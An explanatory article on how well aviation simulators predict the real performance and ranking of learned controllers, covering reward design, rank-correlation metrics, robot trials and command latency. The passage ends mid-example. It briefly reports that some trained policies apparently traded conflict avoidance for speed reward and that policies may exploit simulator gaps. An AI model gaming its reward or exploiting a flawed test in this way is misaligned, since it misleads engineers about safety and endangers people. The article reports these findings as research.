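# Sim-to-real gap in aviation simulators for learned controllers: latency, weather, sensors and evidence of fidelity

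## What are learned controllers in aviation, and what do their simulators represent?

A learned controller is software that chooses control actions by rules acquired from data or simulated experience, where a conventional controller follows rules that an engineer wrote down. Researchers call its rule for choosing a *policy*. Learned controllers can fly a small drone, advise a pilot to climb away from an approaching aircraft, or adjust the speeds of a stream of traffic. (Air traffic controllers are people. A learned controller may do part of their job.)

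Most of these policies learn in simulators, and researchers mostly compare them there as well. Every simulator leaves something out, such as wind, errors in position data or the delay before a command takes effect. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a controller performs in a simulator and in the real system. Anyone relying on simulated results before a flight test has to judge how large that gap is and whether it could hide a danger.

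### One command through the loop

A controller repeatedly senses, decides and acts. For example, Aziz and Wei (2026), in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, trained a policy that keeps aircraft apart by changing their speeds.

Suppose aircraft A and B are flying towards the same crossing point. Each determines its position by satellite navigation and broadcasts it over ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast), a radio system that nearby aircraft and ground stations can receive. Software acting for A uses B's broadcast to calculate the difference between B's distance and the permitted minimum, B's bearing from A's nose, and B's relative speed along and across the line between them. It adds A's airspeed and the difference between that and A's preferred speed. The policy, a neural network, takes these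 numbers and assigns a probability to each of three advisories (slow down, hold or speed up). If the resulting advisory is "slow down", A's target speed falls by 5 knots and the aircraft begins to decelerate. One second later the loop repeats with new positions.

A single command of this kind has little effect. A speed difference of 5 knots takes twelve minutes to open a gap of one nautical mile, so the policy has to act early or issue many commands in a row.

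In a real aircraft, each step from sensing to action can add error or delay. A position fix can be slightly off, a broadcast can be lost, and a pilot can take several seconds to respond. Action latency is the time between the moment a controller's information describes and the moment its command takes effect. Aziz and Wei exclude some of these errors by assuming accurate ADS-B data and error-free communications.

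### Three different jobs

Some learned controllers steer a single aircraft, and the hard part to simulate is the physics of the vehicle. *AirGym* (2025) is a platform for training policies to fly a quadrotor, and it runs many copies of the simulation in parallel. Its users choose whether the policy commands position, velocity, attitude or rotation rate, and conventional control software handles the layers beneath. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) packages the non-linear flight dynamics of the F-16 fighter for training policies.

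Collision avoidance covers roughly the last minute before two aircraft would meet. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the final layer of protection, after airspace design and flight planning and then the instructions of air traffic controllers. The system that airliners carry today, TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), uses hand-written rules. It extends both flight paths in straight lines, projects a climb and a descent assuming the pilot responds after five seconds, and picks the direction that gives more vertical room. It then issues the weakest advisory that achieves the required separation. For its successor, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), engineers computed the policy from a probabilistic model of how encounters unfold, using an optimisation method called dynamic programming. The policy still depends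 on that model, even though it was not learned by trial and error.

The remaining job, which Aziz and Wei's policy does, is keeping many aircraft apart, minutes ahead and at distances of miles. This is difficult because the aircraft interact, so slowing one to clear a conflict can create another with the aircraft behind.

As of late 2026, learned controllers do not separate air traffic in operational use. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does use an AI tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) to manage traffic flow. The FAA introduced it around Washington on 21 September (General Aviation News, *FAA Launches New AI Air Traffic Control Tool*, 2026) and extended it nationwide on 10 November (Ortutay and Funk, *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*, 2026). SMART predicts congestion and makes recommendations that people may decline,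 but it does not separate aircraft.

### Reinforcement learning and its appetite for simulation

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard scheme. At each time step, the policy receives a description of the current state and selects an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. Over many repetitions, the training algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that led to more total reward.

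"In total" has an exact meaning. If the reward at step *t* is *r<sub>t</sub>*, training seeks the policy π with the highest expected value of

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

where *T* is the number of steps and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Aziz and Wei use γ = 0.99 with one step per second, so a penalty 100 seconds away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

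The designer writes the reward, which has to include every goal the policy is trained to pursue. In Aziz and Wei's version, an aircraft with no predicted conflict earns reward for flying near its preferred speed. A predicted conflict brings a penalty that grows as the time remaining shrinks, and coming closer than the required minimum separation adds another. A near mid-air collision, a pass close enough to serve as a proxy for a collision, brings a large fixed penalty. A policy can earn a high total reward without being safe. Aziz and Wei suspect that their larger networks learned to increase the speed reward at the expense of avoiding conflicts.

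Simulation is hard to avoid because training takes so much traffic. Aziz and Wei ran eight simulations in parallel and needed about 75 days of simulated traffic. The policy also learns to avoid near-collisions partly by having them, which nobody could permit in real airspace. Because the policy learns in the simulator, it adapts to the simulator's gaps too. If the simulated air is always still, for example, the policy can't learn about wind from its rewards and penalties.

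### What a traffic simulator computes

BlueSky is an open-source air traffic simulator from Delft University of Technology, and a large share of the research on learned separation uses it. Hoekstra and Ellerbroek built it so researchers could compare results on a common tool without licensed data (*BlueSky ATC Simulator Project*, 2016). Users control aircraft with short text commands, such as HDG for heading, ALT for altitude and SPD for speed. A learned controller can use the same kinds of command.

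A traffic simulator stores a current state and a target for each aircraft. In *ASTRA* (2026), a simulator for training air traffic controllers, the state consists of latitude, longitude, altitude, heading, airspeed, vertical speed and bank angle, and the target consists of altitude, heading, airspeed and turn rate. A command changes the target, and each time step then moves the state closer to it.

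BlueSky does this in steps of 0.05 seconds by default. A simplified autopilot works out the aircraft's target speed, heading and vertical speed. If the user has switched on automatic conflict resolution, that module can override the autopilot. A performance model computes thrust and drag and limits the targets to what the aircraft type can do. BlueSky then updates the airspeed and moves the aircraft. For the 5-knot reduction above, the target changes at once and the speed follows over a few seconds.

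BlueSky models each aircraft as a point with mass but no shape or rotational inertia, so it responds instantly to a change of pitch. This simplification is reasonable for predicting where hundreds of aircraft will be in ten minutes. *A Radically Open Source, Open Data, No License Approach* (Hoekstra, Ellerbroek and Sun, 2025) reports that BlueSky can simulate more than 10,000 vehicles faster than real time. It also lists wind and turbulence models among the program's features and includes a request for users to help supply missing weather and wind data. A BlueSky study that assumes still air therefore reflects the study designers' choice or a lack of data more than a limit of the program.

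The length of a time step varies a good deal between simulators. Carvell and colleagues use a digital twin platform, BluebirdDT, that updates every six seconds to match British radar. An airliner at 480 knots covers 0.8 nautical miles in that time.

BlueSky-Gym connects BlueSky to Gymnasium, a standard programming interface for reinforcement learning. The training program calls one function to start a scenario and another to submit an action and receive the new observation and reward. Groot, Leto and colleagues supply seven ready-made tasks in *BlueSky-Gym*. The policy sets vertical speed in two tasks, heading in two, and both heading and speed in three, so none combines vertical and horizontal control. Only one aircraft learns in each task, while the rest follow fixed logic, and Groot and colleagues acknowledge that the traffic is not highly complex or realistic. They randomise every scenario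 because a policy that always meets the same one can memorise a sequence of actions. By contrast, in *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (2025), a BlueSky study of urban air traffic, 136 aircraft flew the same routes with the same take-off times in every training run.

### What a flight-dynamics simulator adds

A policy that steers one aircraft needs physics that a point-mass model leaves out. A flight-dynamics simulator models the aircraft as a body that can pitch, roll and yaw, and computes the forces and turning moments on it. *Stochastic High Fidelity Autonomous Fixed Wing Aircraft Flight Simulator* (2023) models the throttle and three control surfaces separately. The elevator creates a moment that changes the angle of the flight path, the ailerons control bank and heading, and the rudder controls sideslip. In a traffic simulator, an order to fly at 2,500 metres only sets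 a new target altitude, but in a flight-dynamics simulator the elevator has to move to rotate the aircraft and hold it at that altitude.

This detail requires short time steps. *BVR Sim* (2026), an environment for air combat beyond visual range, updates tactical decisions every 0.4 seconds but integrates the flight dynamics in steps of 0.02 seconds or less. Traffic simulators omit this detail because it requires more computation and because detailed data on individual aircraft types are scarce.

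### Measuring simulators and safety

Accuracy is how closely a simulator's outputs match measured data, by a stated metric and threshold. Fidelity is how completely and realistically the simulator represents the features of the real system that matter for the simulator's intended use. A simulator can be accurate without having high fidelity. For example, a point-mass model might predict climb times accurately but be useless for studying gusts.

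Loss of separation means that two aircraft are closer than both the lateral and vertical minimums at the same time, for example 5 nautical miles and 1,000 feet en route. Aircraft 2 nautical miles apart laterally are therefore still separated if one is 1,000 feet above the other.

A near mid-air collision (NMAC) is a much closer encounter, which crewed aviation defines as within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, about 150 by 30 metres. *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (2023) traces these figures to a 1969 FAA study of about 4,500 near misses, in which pilots had estimated the distances. It also argues that the figures overstate the danger between drones with a wingspan of a metre or less. Drone studies often set their own distance, such as 100 metres, and so do some studies of other aircraft. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022), on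 detecting intruding aircraft, uses 100 metres horizontally and 50 vertically. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) counts even a loss of separation only within 50 metres, a third of crewed aviation's horizontal NMAC distance. NMAC counts from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same distances.

The usual measure of a safety system is the risk ratio:

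$$\text{risk ratio}=\frac{P(\text{NMAC with the system})}{P(\text{NMAC without the system})}$$

over the same encounters. Lower is better, and a value above 1 means that the system does harm. Katz and colleagues report that simulations credit TCAS with cutting collision risk by a factor of about 8 when one of the two aircraft carries it, which corresponds to a risk ratio near 0.12.

*Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) splits the risk ratio into an unresolved part, from NMACs that the system failed to prevent, and an induced part, from NMACs that it caused. Suppose 100 encounters in a set end in an NMAC without the system. With the system, 10 of those still do, and so do 5 others that would have passed safely. The risk ratio is 0.15, of which 0.05 is induced. The induced part depends on which encounters are in the set. In *Risk-Driven Design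 of Perception Systems*, every encounter ends in an NMAC if nobody acts, so the system cannot induce one.

### Speed-only control as an example

Traffic-control research usually simplifies the available actions as well as the physics. Carvell and colleagues reviewed earlier formulations and found that most omitted vertical control. An influential early study by Brittain and Wei allowed only speed changes, with all aircraft at one level. Others allowed only heading changes, or heading and speed changes. Air traffic controllers constantly use altitude to separate aircraft and to manage their climbs and descents. They also try to issue few instructions, since each one takes up radio time and a pilot's attention, but many formulations don't penalize extra instructions. Carvell and colleagues do address the number of instructions, but they also simplify the task by training lateral and vertical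 control separately, with at most two aircraft.

In Aziz and Wei's formulation, the learned controller can change only the aircraft's speed. Up to 20 aircraft fly along two straight routes that cross in a circular sector with a radius of about 30 nautical miles. Loss of separation (within 5 nautical miles) and a near mid-air collision, or NMAC (within 500 feet), depend only on horizontal distance. Unlike airliners, the aircraft can slow to a hover. After an NMAC, the simulator removes the aircraft involved, so one near-collision cannot lead to another.

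On an unfamiliar layout where three routes merge, Aziz and Wei's preferred network averaged 30 seconds of lost separation per episode, summed over all pairs of aircraft. On randomly generated routes, it averaged 1,569 seconds. They attribute the weaker performance partly to the speed-only commands, which meant the network could not resolve a conflict by ordering a climb.

They compared four networks: three versions of their own design, with one, two or three processing layers, and an older design. The averages below cover the training layout and three new ones.

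| Network | NMACs per episode | Seconds of lost separation per episode |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.002 | 678 |
| Two layers | 0.001 | 1,153 |
| Three layers | 0.037 | 966 |
| Older design | 0.027 | 1,115 |

The two-layer network has the fewest near mid-air collisions (NMACs) but the most time in lost separation. Its lead over the one-layer network on NMACs is weak evidence because it rests on very few events, and Aziz and Wei prefer the one-layer version. Even so, the safety ranking of the controllers depends on whether one counts NMACs or time in lost separation.

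## How can a simulator's omission change which controller looks safest?

Developers use simulators to estimate failure rates, such as the number of near mid-air collisions (NMACs) in 10,000 encounters, and to choose between controllers. Choosing only requires ranking the controllers correctly. If a simulator underestimates every controller's risk by half, its estimates are badly wrong, but developers can still use it to identify the safest controller. Even small errors can lead them to choose the wrong one if the controllers are similarly safe.

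A simulator's omission can change which controller looks safest when it affects the controllers unequally. Leaving out delay, for example, may overstate the safety of a controller that reacts at the last moment much more than that of one that keeps wide margins.

### When the simulated order survives

Let *S* be a controller's simulated risk and *R* its real risk, and call the difference between them the simulator's error, *e* = *R* − *S*. The error can be different for each controller. For two controllers A and B,

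$$R_A=S_A+e_A,\qquad R_B=S_B+e_B$$

Suppose A looks safer in simulation, so *S<sub>A</sub>* < *S<sub>B</sub>*. A is really safer if *S<sub>A</sub>* + *e<sub>A</sub>* < *S<sub>B</sub>* + *e<sub>B</sub>*, which rearranges to

$$S_B-S_A>e_A-e_B$$

For the ranking to hold, the simulated difference in risk between the two controllers must exceed the difference between the simulator's errors in estimating those risks. Equal errors cancel out, however large they are. The ranking also holds if the omission multiplies both risks by the same factor.

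Nobody knows the errors exactly before flight testing, but a bound on them can be enough to rank two controllers. If no error is larger than ε in either direction, the two controllers' errors differ by at most 2ε, so a simulated margin above 2ε means their order will be the same in flight.

The invented counts below show both cases for four controllers, each flown through 10,000 encounters.

| Controller | Simulated NMACs | Real NMACs, common error | Real NMACs, controller-specific error |
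|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 45 (+25) | 60 (+40) |
| B | 30 | 55 (+25) | 40 (+10) |
| C | 45 | 70 (+25) | 50 (+5) |
| D | 80 | 105 (+25) | 100 (+20) |

With the common error, the simulator misses more than half of A's NMACs but still ranks the controllers correctly. With controller-specific errors, A drops from first to third. A's margin over B is 10, but their errors differ by 30. B stays ahead of C because its margin of 15 exceeds the difference of 5 between their errors. Errors in the last column average about 19, against 25 in the column before it, so the simulator that is more accurate on average gives the worse ranking.

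When a developer compares a hand-written rule with a learned policy in the simulator where the policy was trained, the simulator's errors are likely to affect the two unequally. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) notes, citing work on robot navigation, that a policy may exploit gaps in the simulator where it was trained. The comparison therefore probably favours the learned policy.

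### Measuring whether two rankings agree

Once several controllers have both simulated and real results, Spearman's rank correlation gives the agreement between the two orders as a single number. Without ties, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

where *N* is the number of controllers and *d<sub>i</sub>* is the difference between controller *i*'s simulated and real ranks. Identical orders give 1 and opposite orders give −1. In the last column of the table, the real order is B, C, A, D. A has moved by two places, B and C by one each, and D not at all, so the squares add up to 6 and ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4.

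Spearman's correlation ignores how much each mistake costs. Li and colleagues therefore proposed the Mean Maximum Rank Violation (MMRV), which weights a mistake by the real difference in performance:

$$V_{ij}=|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big],\qquad \text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j V_{ij}$$

The term in bold equals 1 if simulation and reality rank the two controllers in different orders, and 0 otherwise. MMRV takes the worst mismatch involving each controller and averages these over all controllers. A lower MMRV is better.

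In the example, the simulator misorders A and B, whose real counts differ by 20, and A and C, whose real counts differ by 10. The worst violation is 20 for A, 20 for B, 10 for C and 0 for D. These four values average 12.5 per 10,000 encounters, or 0.00125.

Suppose two other simulators each rank these controllers with one pair swapped. The first swaps B and C, which actually differ by 10 NMACs, and the second swaps A and D, which differ by 40. Both have a Spearman correlation of 0.8, but the MMRV is 5 per 10,000 for the first and 20 for the second.

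MMRV can hide a serious ranking mistake when failures are rare. Li and colleagues designed it for success rates that may differ by tens of percentage points, where a value of 0.02 is very good. NMAC probabilities are so small that every MMRV will be close to zero. The value of 0.00125 above looks very good, yet a developer who trusted the simulator would pick A and have 50% more NMACs than with B. Dividing MMRV by the safest controller's real risk would give 12.5/40, or about 0.31, and make the mistake visible.

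Pooling tasks can also mislead. *H2RBench* (2026), a robotics benchmark, computes Spearman's correlation over 16 combinations of method and task. Tasks that are easy both in simulation and in reality raise this correlation, even when the simulator ranks the methods badly within each task. *H2RBench* also reports MMRV for each task, which avoids this problem.

### What paired trials of robot arms show

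Researchers in robot manipulation have run the paired trials that these measures require. The policies they test usually move a robot arm in response to camera images and a written instruction. Li and colleagues ran about 1,500 evaluation episodes and found that performance in their simulated environments, called SIMPLER, correlated strongly with real performance. They built SIMPLER to show which of two policies was better, without trying to reproduce real success rates exactly.

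Unlike most learned aviation controllers, Li and colleagues' policies learned from real data and were only tested in the simulator, so they had no chance to adapt to its faults.

In *DREAM*, Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026) built a simulated copy of a robot's workspace from a short video, then tested three kinds of policy on two tasks in the copy and on the real robot. They found no rank violations on either task (MMRV 0.000). Simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points below the real ones in every case but one, where the two were equal. Because the errors were similar, all between 0 and 14 points, any policy that led another by more than 14 points in simulation also had to lead it on the real robot.

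However, the test was not very demanding. Sato and colleagues included one type of policy to widen the range of performance, which makes it easier to rank the policies correctly. They also ran only 15 trials per policy and task, so each trial counts for nearly 7 percentage points.

Other recent results are similarly favourable. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean MMRV of 0.018 over seven tasks and five types of policy. The mean Pearson correlation, which measures how closely simulated and real scores follow a straight line, was 0.911. The correlation was more than 0.59 lower when the same policies were run in an earlier simulator without being adapted to it. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) replaces the physics engine with a video-generation model and reports that this model ranked eight variants of a policy accurately.

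### Is one reversal in nine more than chance?

*YUBI-Real2Sim* (Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulation could guide a choice between two policies, comparing a pair on three tasks in each of three scenes, with 20 real and 80 simulated trials per policy. The same policy performed better in both simulated and real trials in eight of the nine comparisons. Random guessing would have about a 2% chance of matching the real trials at least eight times.

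As an estimator, the same simulator was poor. Its success rates were off by 31 percentage points on average.

The one reversal came from a task of picking up and placing a cup:

| Trials | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 1 minus policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 8 of 20 (40%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | +5 points |
| Simulated | 30 of 80 (37.5%) | 59 of 80 (73.75%) | −36.25 points |

The reversal is within sampling error, because the real trials are too few to show which policy is better. The two policies differ by one success in those trials, and an approximate 95% interval for the real difference runs from −25 to +35 percentage points. If the true difference were 5 points, an 80% chance of detecting it would require nearly 1,500 real trials of each policy.

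There is better evidence that the simulator's error depended on the policy. The simulated rate was within 2.5 points of the measured rate for policy 1 but almost 39 points too favorable for policy 2. The difference between the two policies in simulation is therefore about 41 points away from the real difference, with an approximate 95% interval of 8 to 74. The interval excludes zero, but the evidence is weaker than it suggests because this comparison was singled out as the exception among nine. Errors this unequal would reverse the order of many pairs of policies. Here, the policies' real performance may have been too close to tell whether the order was reversed.

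Nishizawa and colleagues also deliberately degraded the simulator's images while leaving the physics, objects and starting positions unchanged. In one comparison, two policies succeeded in 15 and 14 of 80 simulated trials. After the researchers cut a hole in the simulated ceiling, those counts fell to 1 and 9, giving a clear lead to the policy that had done worse on the real robot. The task was to place tape in a box, but the policies received wide-angle camera images in which the ceiling could appear.

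Rebuilding the scenes from fewer images had a larger effect. When the researchers used only the central camera view and randomly discarded 30% of the frames, agreement with the real order fell to six of nine comparisons. Image-quality scores did not show which comparisons were unreliable. The best score correctly classified 32 of 45 cases as reliable or unreliable, but assuming that every ranking was reliable would have been correct in 35.

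### One simulator can be right about some conditions and wrong about others

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) is less encouraging. It compares five policies in three simulators and on a real robot, under changes to the scene's appearance, its layout, the wording of the instruction and the object to handle. For changes in appearance such as blur and lighting, the orders from best to worst were:

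| Where tested | Order of policies | Spearman | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | E, C, A, D, B | – | – |
| VLA-Arena | C, B, A, E, D | 0.0 | 0.188 |
| SIMPLER | E, D, C, A, B | 0.7 | 0.102 |
| REALM | C, E, B, A, D | 0.6 | 0.046 |

SIMPLER has the better Spearman correlation, and REALM has the better MMRV. A developer who will deploy only one policy needs the simulator to rank the best one first. Only SIMPLER does this, and neither metric measures it directly.

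VLA-Arena's ranking was unrelated to the real one here, but it matched the real ranking perfectly when the wording of the instruction changed. Validating a simulator under one kind of disturbance is therefore weak evidence that it will be accurate under another. Likewise, an airspace simulator that ranks controllers correctly in wind could misrank them when position data are wrong.

The real order is also uncertain because each policy had only five real trials per task and disturbance. In a separate check, *AutoEval* (2025) found that SIMPLER's simulated scores agreed less well with human-run robot trials than did scores from an automated system that tested the policies on real robots.

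Some changes act like a common error. In REALM, replacing a banana with a carrot, a cucumber or other objects changed the policies' success rates but never their order. Training the policies briefly in REALM before testing them raised REALM's average Spearman correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. The benefit peaked at 10 demonstrations per task. With 20, the effects of different disturbances on the policies matched reality less well than with no such training, probably because the policies had begun to overfit to the simulator.

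### Paired rankings in aviation

A search of preprints found no aviation study that ranks several controllers both in simulation and in flight and reports Spearman's correlation or MMRV. The search may have missed one, but the evidence on whether simulators preserve rankings currently comes mainly from tabletop robot arms. Those robots face no wind or surveillance errors, and their grasps fail often enough that a few dozen trials produce enough failures to count.

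The closest case is from drone racing. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained two policies. One trained alone and was rewarded for progress towards the next gate, while the other trained against an opponent and was rewarded mainly for getting ahead. Both trained in the same simulator, with the same randomisation, and flew the same type of drone. Neither policy collided in the simulated runs used for comparison with real flight. In real flight, the policy trained against an opponent collided less often and had fewer crashes that ended its run.

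If a simulator records no failures for either controller, the margin between them is zero, so their order depends entirely on the errors. MMRV treats such a tie as half as bad as a full reversal. The evidence from these flights is limited because each track had only three real races of three laps.

The real races also exposed an error that depended on the opponent. The policy trained against an opponent outperformed the solo-trained one in their direct races, but their average win rates over all opponents were equal because of a third policy, which transferred badly from simulation and lost to every other policy. Its erratic flying led to three draws with the opponent-trained policy, which crashed in two of them while clearly ahead.

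### The order also depends on tuning and on the measure

Even within one simulator, the ranking of controllers can change. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025) compares learned and conventional drone controllers in simulation and gives them equal access to data, optimisation and information about the path ahead. All of them improved, so a comparison without equal access would partly have measured how much effort each controller had received.

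*How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons* (Dao, Nguyen and Le, 2026) shows how much the ranking of controllers can change, though its four main controllers are conventional, not learned. With the original settings, a sliding-mode controller came last, with an average position error of 1.1 metres. After the researchers tried twelve settings for every controller, it came first with 0.12 metres. It stayed first on new test conditions, but its lead depended on a wider search range for one setting. With the same range as the others, its error was 0.228 metres, about level with a standard PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller at 0.231.

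All four controllers completed all 50 runs of the main test, before and after tuning, so they would have tied on crashes. The PID controller had the smoothest control both times. The task also matters. In *AirGym*'s benchmark of learned drone policies, the best type of command varied by task.

### Fewer losses of separation, deeper intrusions

Two Delft studies in BlueSky show how much the choice of measure matters when comparing methods of resolving conflicts, which are predicted losses of separation between aircraft. None of the methods is learned.

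The Modified Voltage Potential (MVP) method extends two aircraft's current paths in straight lines and finds where they would pass closest. If the aircraft would pass too close, it changes speed or heading to push them apart, as if they repelled each other. The solution-space method maps every combination of speed and heading that the aircraft could fly, rules out those leading to a loss of separation with any neighbour, and picks from the rest. Both draw on the velocity obstacle, the set of velocities that would bring an aircraft too close to another.

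Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2019), in *Analysis of Conflict Resolution Methods for Manned and Unmanned Aviation*, compared MVP and the solution-space method with a method in which aircraft negotiate their manoeuvres and one that picks the best-scoring manoeuvre from a list. They simulated airliners and small drones at three traffic densities each, all cruising at one level and without wind. MVP had the fewest losses of separation. Aircraft using it had more conflicts than those using the solution-space method but spent less total time in conflict, so the ranking of these two methods depends on whether one counts conflicts or measures their duration.

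Ribeiro and colleagues measured the severity of a loss of separation as

$$\text{severity}=\frac{R_{\text{pz}}-d}{R_{\text{pz}}}$$

where *R*<sub>pz</sub> is the required horizontal distance and *d* is the distance at the closest point. With a 5-nautical-mile minimum, passing at 4 miles has a severity of 0.2 and passing at 1 mile has a severity of 0.8. MVP did best on this measure too.

MVP did worse in a later comparison with A3, a method that uses intent information, meaning where the other aircraft plan to go. In *iFly in BlueSky*, Van Baardwijk (2026) found that A3 had substantially fewer conflicts and losses of separation at all three traffic densities, and that its manoeuvres set off fewer further conflicts. When A3 did lose separation, however, the intrusions were larger than with MVP.

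Which method is safer then depends on how one weighs frequency against depth. For example, if one method had ten losses with an average severity of 0.6 and another had 25 with an average of 0.2, the first would be safer by count but worse by total severity, at 6 against 5. Counting NMACs could change the order again, because only the deepest intrusions qualify.

The efficiency results also depend on the comparison. In the 2019 test, MVP added the least flight time of the four methods. Against A3, it added a lot of time because it resolved conflicts by changing speed. A3 added little time but deviated further from the planned route.

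The simulator may also favour A3, which relies on other aircraft doing what they planned, over MVP, which uses only their current positions and velocities. If real aircraft depart from their plans more often than simulated ones, A3 will probably have a larger error than MVP and a smaller lead than it had in simulation.

Ribeiro and colleagues warn that their results depend on the tool and the scenarios. In their scenarios, the negotiating method did worse than MVP, but they cite earlier research in which a similar method kept 48 drones safely apart within 22 square nautical miles.

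The mix of encounters alone can reverse an order. Suppose controller A has an NMAC in 1 of every 1,000 crossing encounters and 9 of every 1,000 overtaking encounters, while controller B has 4 per 1,000 in both. If a fraction *w* of encounters are crossings, A's overall rate per 1,000 is

$$w\cdot 1+(1-w)\cdot 9=9-8w$$

A's overall rate is below B's rate of 4 only if *w* exceeds 0.625. A simulator that generates only crossings will favour A, even if overtaking makes up half of the real encounters and B is safer.

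## What happens when commands take effect late?

The simplest simulator applies each command as soon as it receives it, so delay is easy to leave out. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* that in most simulators actions take effect instantly, whereas real mechanical parts respond late. Leaving out this delay favours controllers that act at the last moment.

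### Where the time goes

Action latency includes the age of the data the controller uses. En route radar updates about every six seconds, so a position can be up to six seconds old when the controller uses it, and is three seconds old on average. Drones can share their positions much more often. In test flights reported in *RVC-NMPC* (Krátký, Pěnička and colleagues, 2026), three drones broadcast over Wi-Fi ten times a second, and each message took 14 milliseconds on average to arrive.

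Computation time varies widely. Krátký and colleagues' collision-avoidance software runs 100 times a second on a small onboard computer. In *Robust MADER*, Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues (2022) timed a planner that took up to 433 milliseconds to compute one path among 250 obstacles.

In airliner operations, people add more delay than the computer does. A voice instruction takes several seconds to speak and read back. A data-link message saves the speaking time, but it has no effect until the pilot reads it and acts. If the instruction is to turn, the aircraft then has to roll into the turn. TCAS allows five seconds for the pilot to respond, and some mathematical proofs about its successor also include pilot delay.

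The table adds up one plausible command for an airliner and one for a small drone. Figures with an asterisk are round assumptions.

| Source of latency | Airliner, voice instruction | Small drone, automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Average age of data between updates | 3 s | 50 ms |
| Computation | 1 s* | 10 ms |
| Radio | 4 s* | 14 ms |
| Pilot response | 5 s | none |
| Actuators and aircraft response | 3 s* | 50 ms* |
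| Total | 16 s | 124 ms |

At 480 knots, the airliner covers about 2.1 nautical miles in those 16 seconds. (Aviation authorities limit the latency of simulators for training pilots, but those limits concern how quickly the simulator responds to the pilot.)

### Why delay breaks the usual training assumption

Reinforcement learning normally treats its task as a Markov decision process. In such a process, the current state and the action chosen now are enough to determine the probabilities of the next state. If *s<sub>t</sub>* is the state at step *t* and *a<sub>t</sub>* the action, then

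$$s_{t+1}\sim T(\,\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)$$

where *T* gives those probabilities. With a delay of *d* steps, the action that takes effect now is an old one:

$$s_{t+1}\sim T(\,\cdot\mid s_t,a_{t-d})$$

A policy whose only input is *s<sub>t</sub>* has no record of the commands it has already issued. Suppose a drone is drifting left and its policy commands a push to the right, which will take effect three steps later. At the next step the drone is still drifting, so the policy commands another push, and then another. When the first push takes effect, two more are still pending. The drone overshoots to the right, and the policy then overcorrects in the other direction.

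For a fixed delay, the remedy is to include the pending actions in the state:

$$x_t=(s_t,\;a_{t-d},\;a_{t-d+1},\;\dots,\;a_{t-1})$$

At each step, the oldest action takes effect and leaves the queue, and the newest joins it. The next *x* then depends only on the current *x* and the current action, so the task is a Markov decision process again. If the observation is also *k* steps old, the queue must hold the last *d* + *k* actions.

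The larger state makes learning harder. A policy with three speed advisories and a delay of five steps has 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 possible queues of pending advisories for every traffic situation, and with a delay of 16 steps it has about 43 million. A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by using a model of the aircraft to predict the state in which the next command will take effect, and letting the policy act on that prediction.

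Neither remedy recovers the lost time. If another aircraft turns unexpectedly, a controller with a three-second delay still cannot respond for three seconds.

Random delay is harder to handle than fixed delay because the controller may be unable to determine which of its commands is in effect. Commands can even arrive out of order. Time stamps show how old the controller's data are, and acknowledgements show which commands have arrived. Developers can also hold every command until the longest possible delay has passed, which makes the delay fixed but always as long as the worst case. Another method is domain randomisation, in which the controller is trained on many randomly drawn delays, though a policy that must cope with all of them may become cautious.

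An actuator usually has a lag, which differs from a pure delay. It starts moving at once but takes time to reach the commanded position. A common model is the first-order lag, written 1/(*Ts* + 1) in control engineering. In this model the actuator's position *y* approaches the command *u* at a rate proportional to the remaining difference:

$$T\,\frac{dy}{dt}=u-y,\qquad y(t)=u\,\big(1-e^{-t/T}\big)$$

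The solution on the right is for an actuator that starts at zero and receives a constant command. The actuator covers 63% of the way to the commanded position after a time *T* and 95% after 3*T*. Adding the actuator's current position to the state is enough here, so the policy does not need a queue of old commands.

Wang and Zhao (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Maneuver Control*, included this kind of lag when training a policy for a small aircraft that changes its thrust by tilting its propeller blades. They chose *T* from measurements of how thrust followed commands. The policy performed flips on the real aircraft without further training, even though its nine inputs did not include blade position. But they also used measured drag, domain randomisation and a fast conventional controller beneath the policy, so the flights do not show how much the lag model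 contributed.

### A reversal in numbers

Suppose a controller has to move an aircraft up to 100 metres sideways to avoid another, and the aircraft can accelerate sideways at 2 m/s². The distance it gains in *t* seconds is

$$\tfrac12\cdot 2\cdot t^2=t^2\ \text{metres}$$

so 100 metres takes 10 seconds. A late-acting controller starts 12 seconds before the aircraft would meet. With no latency it could gain 144 metres, which is more than enough. With 3 seconds of latency, it has 9 seconds left and gains only 81 metres.

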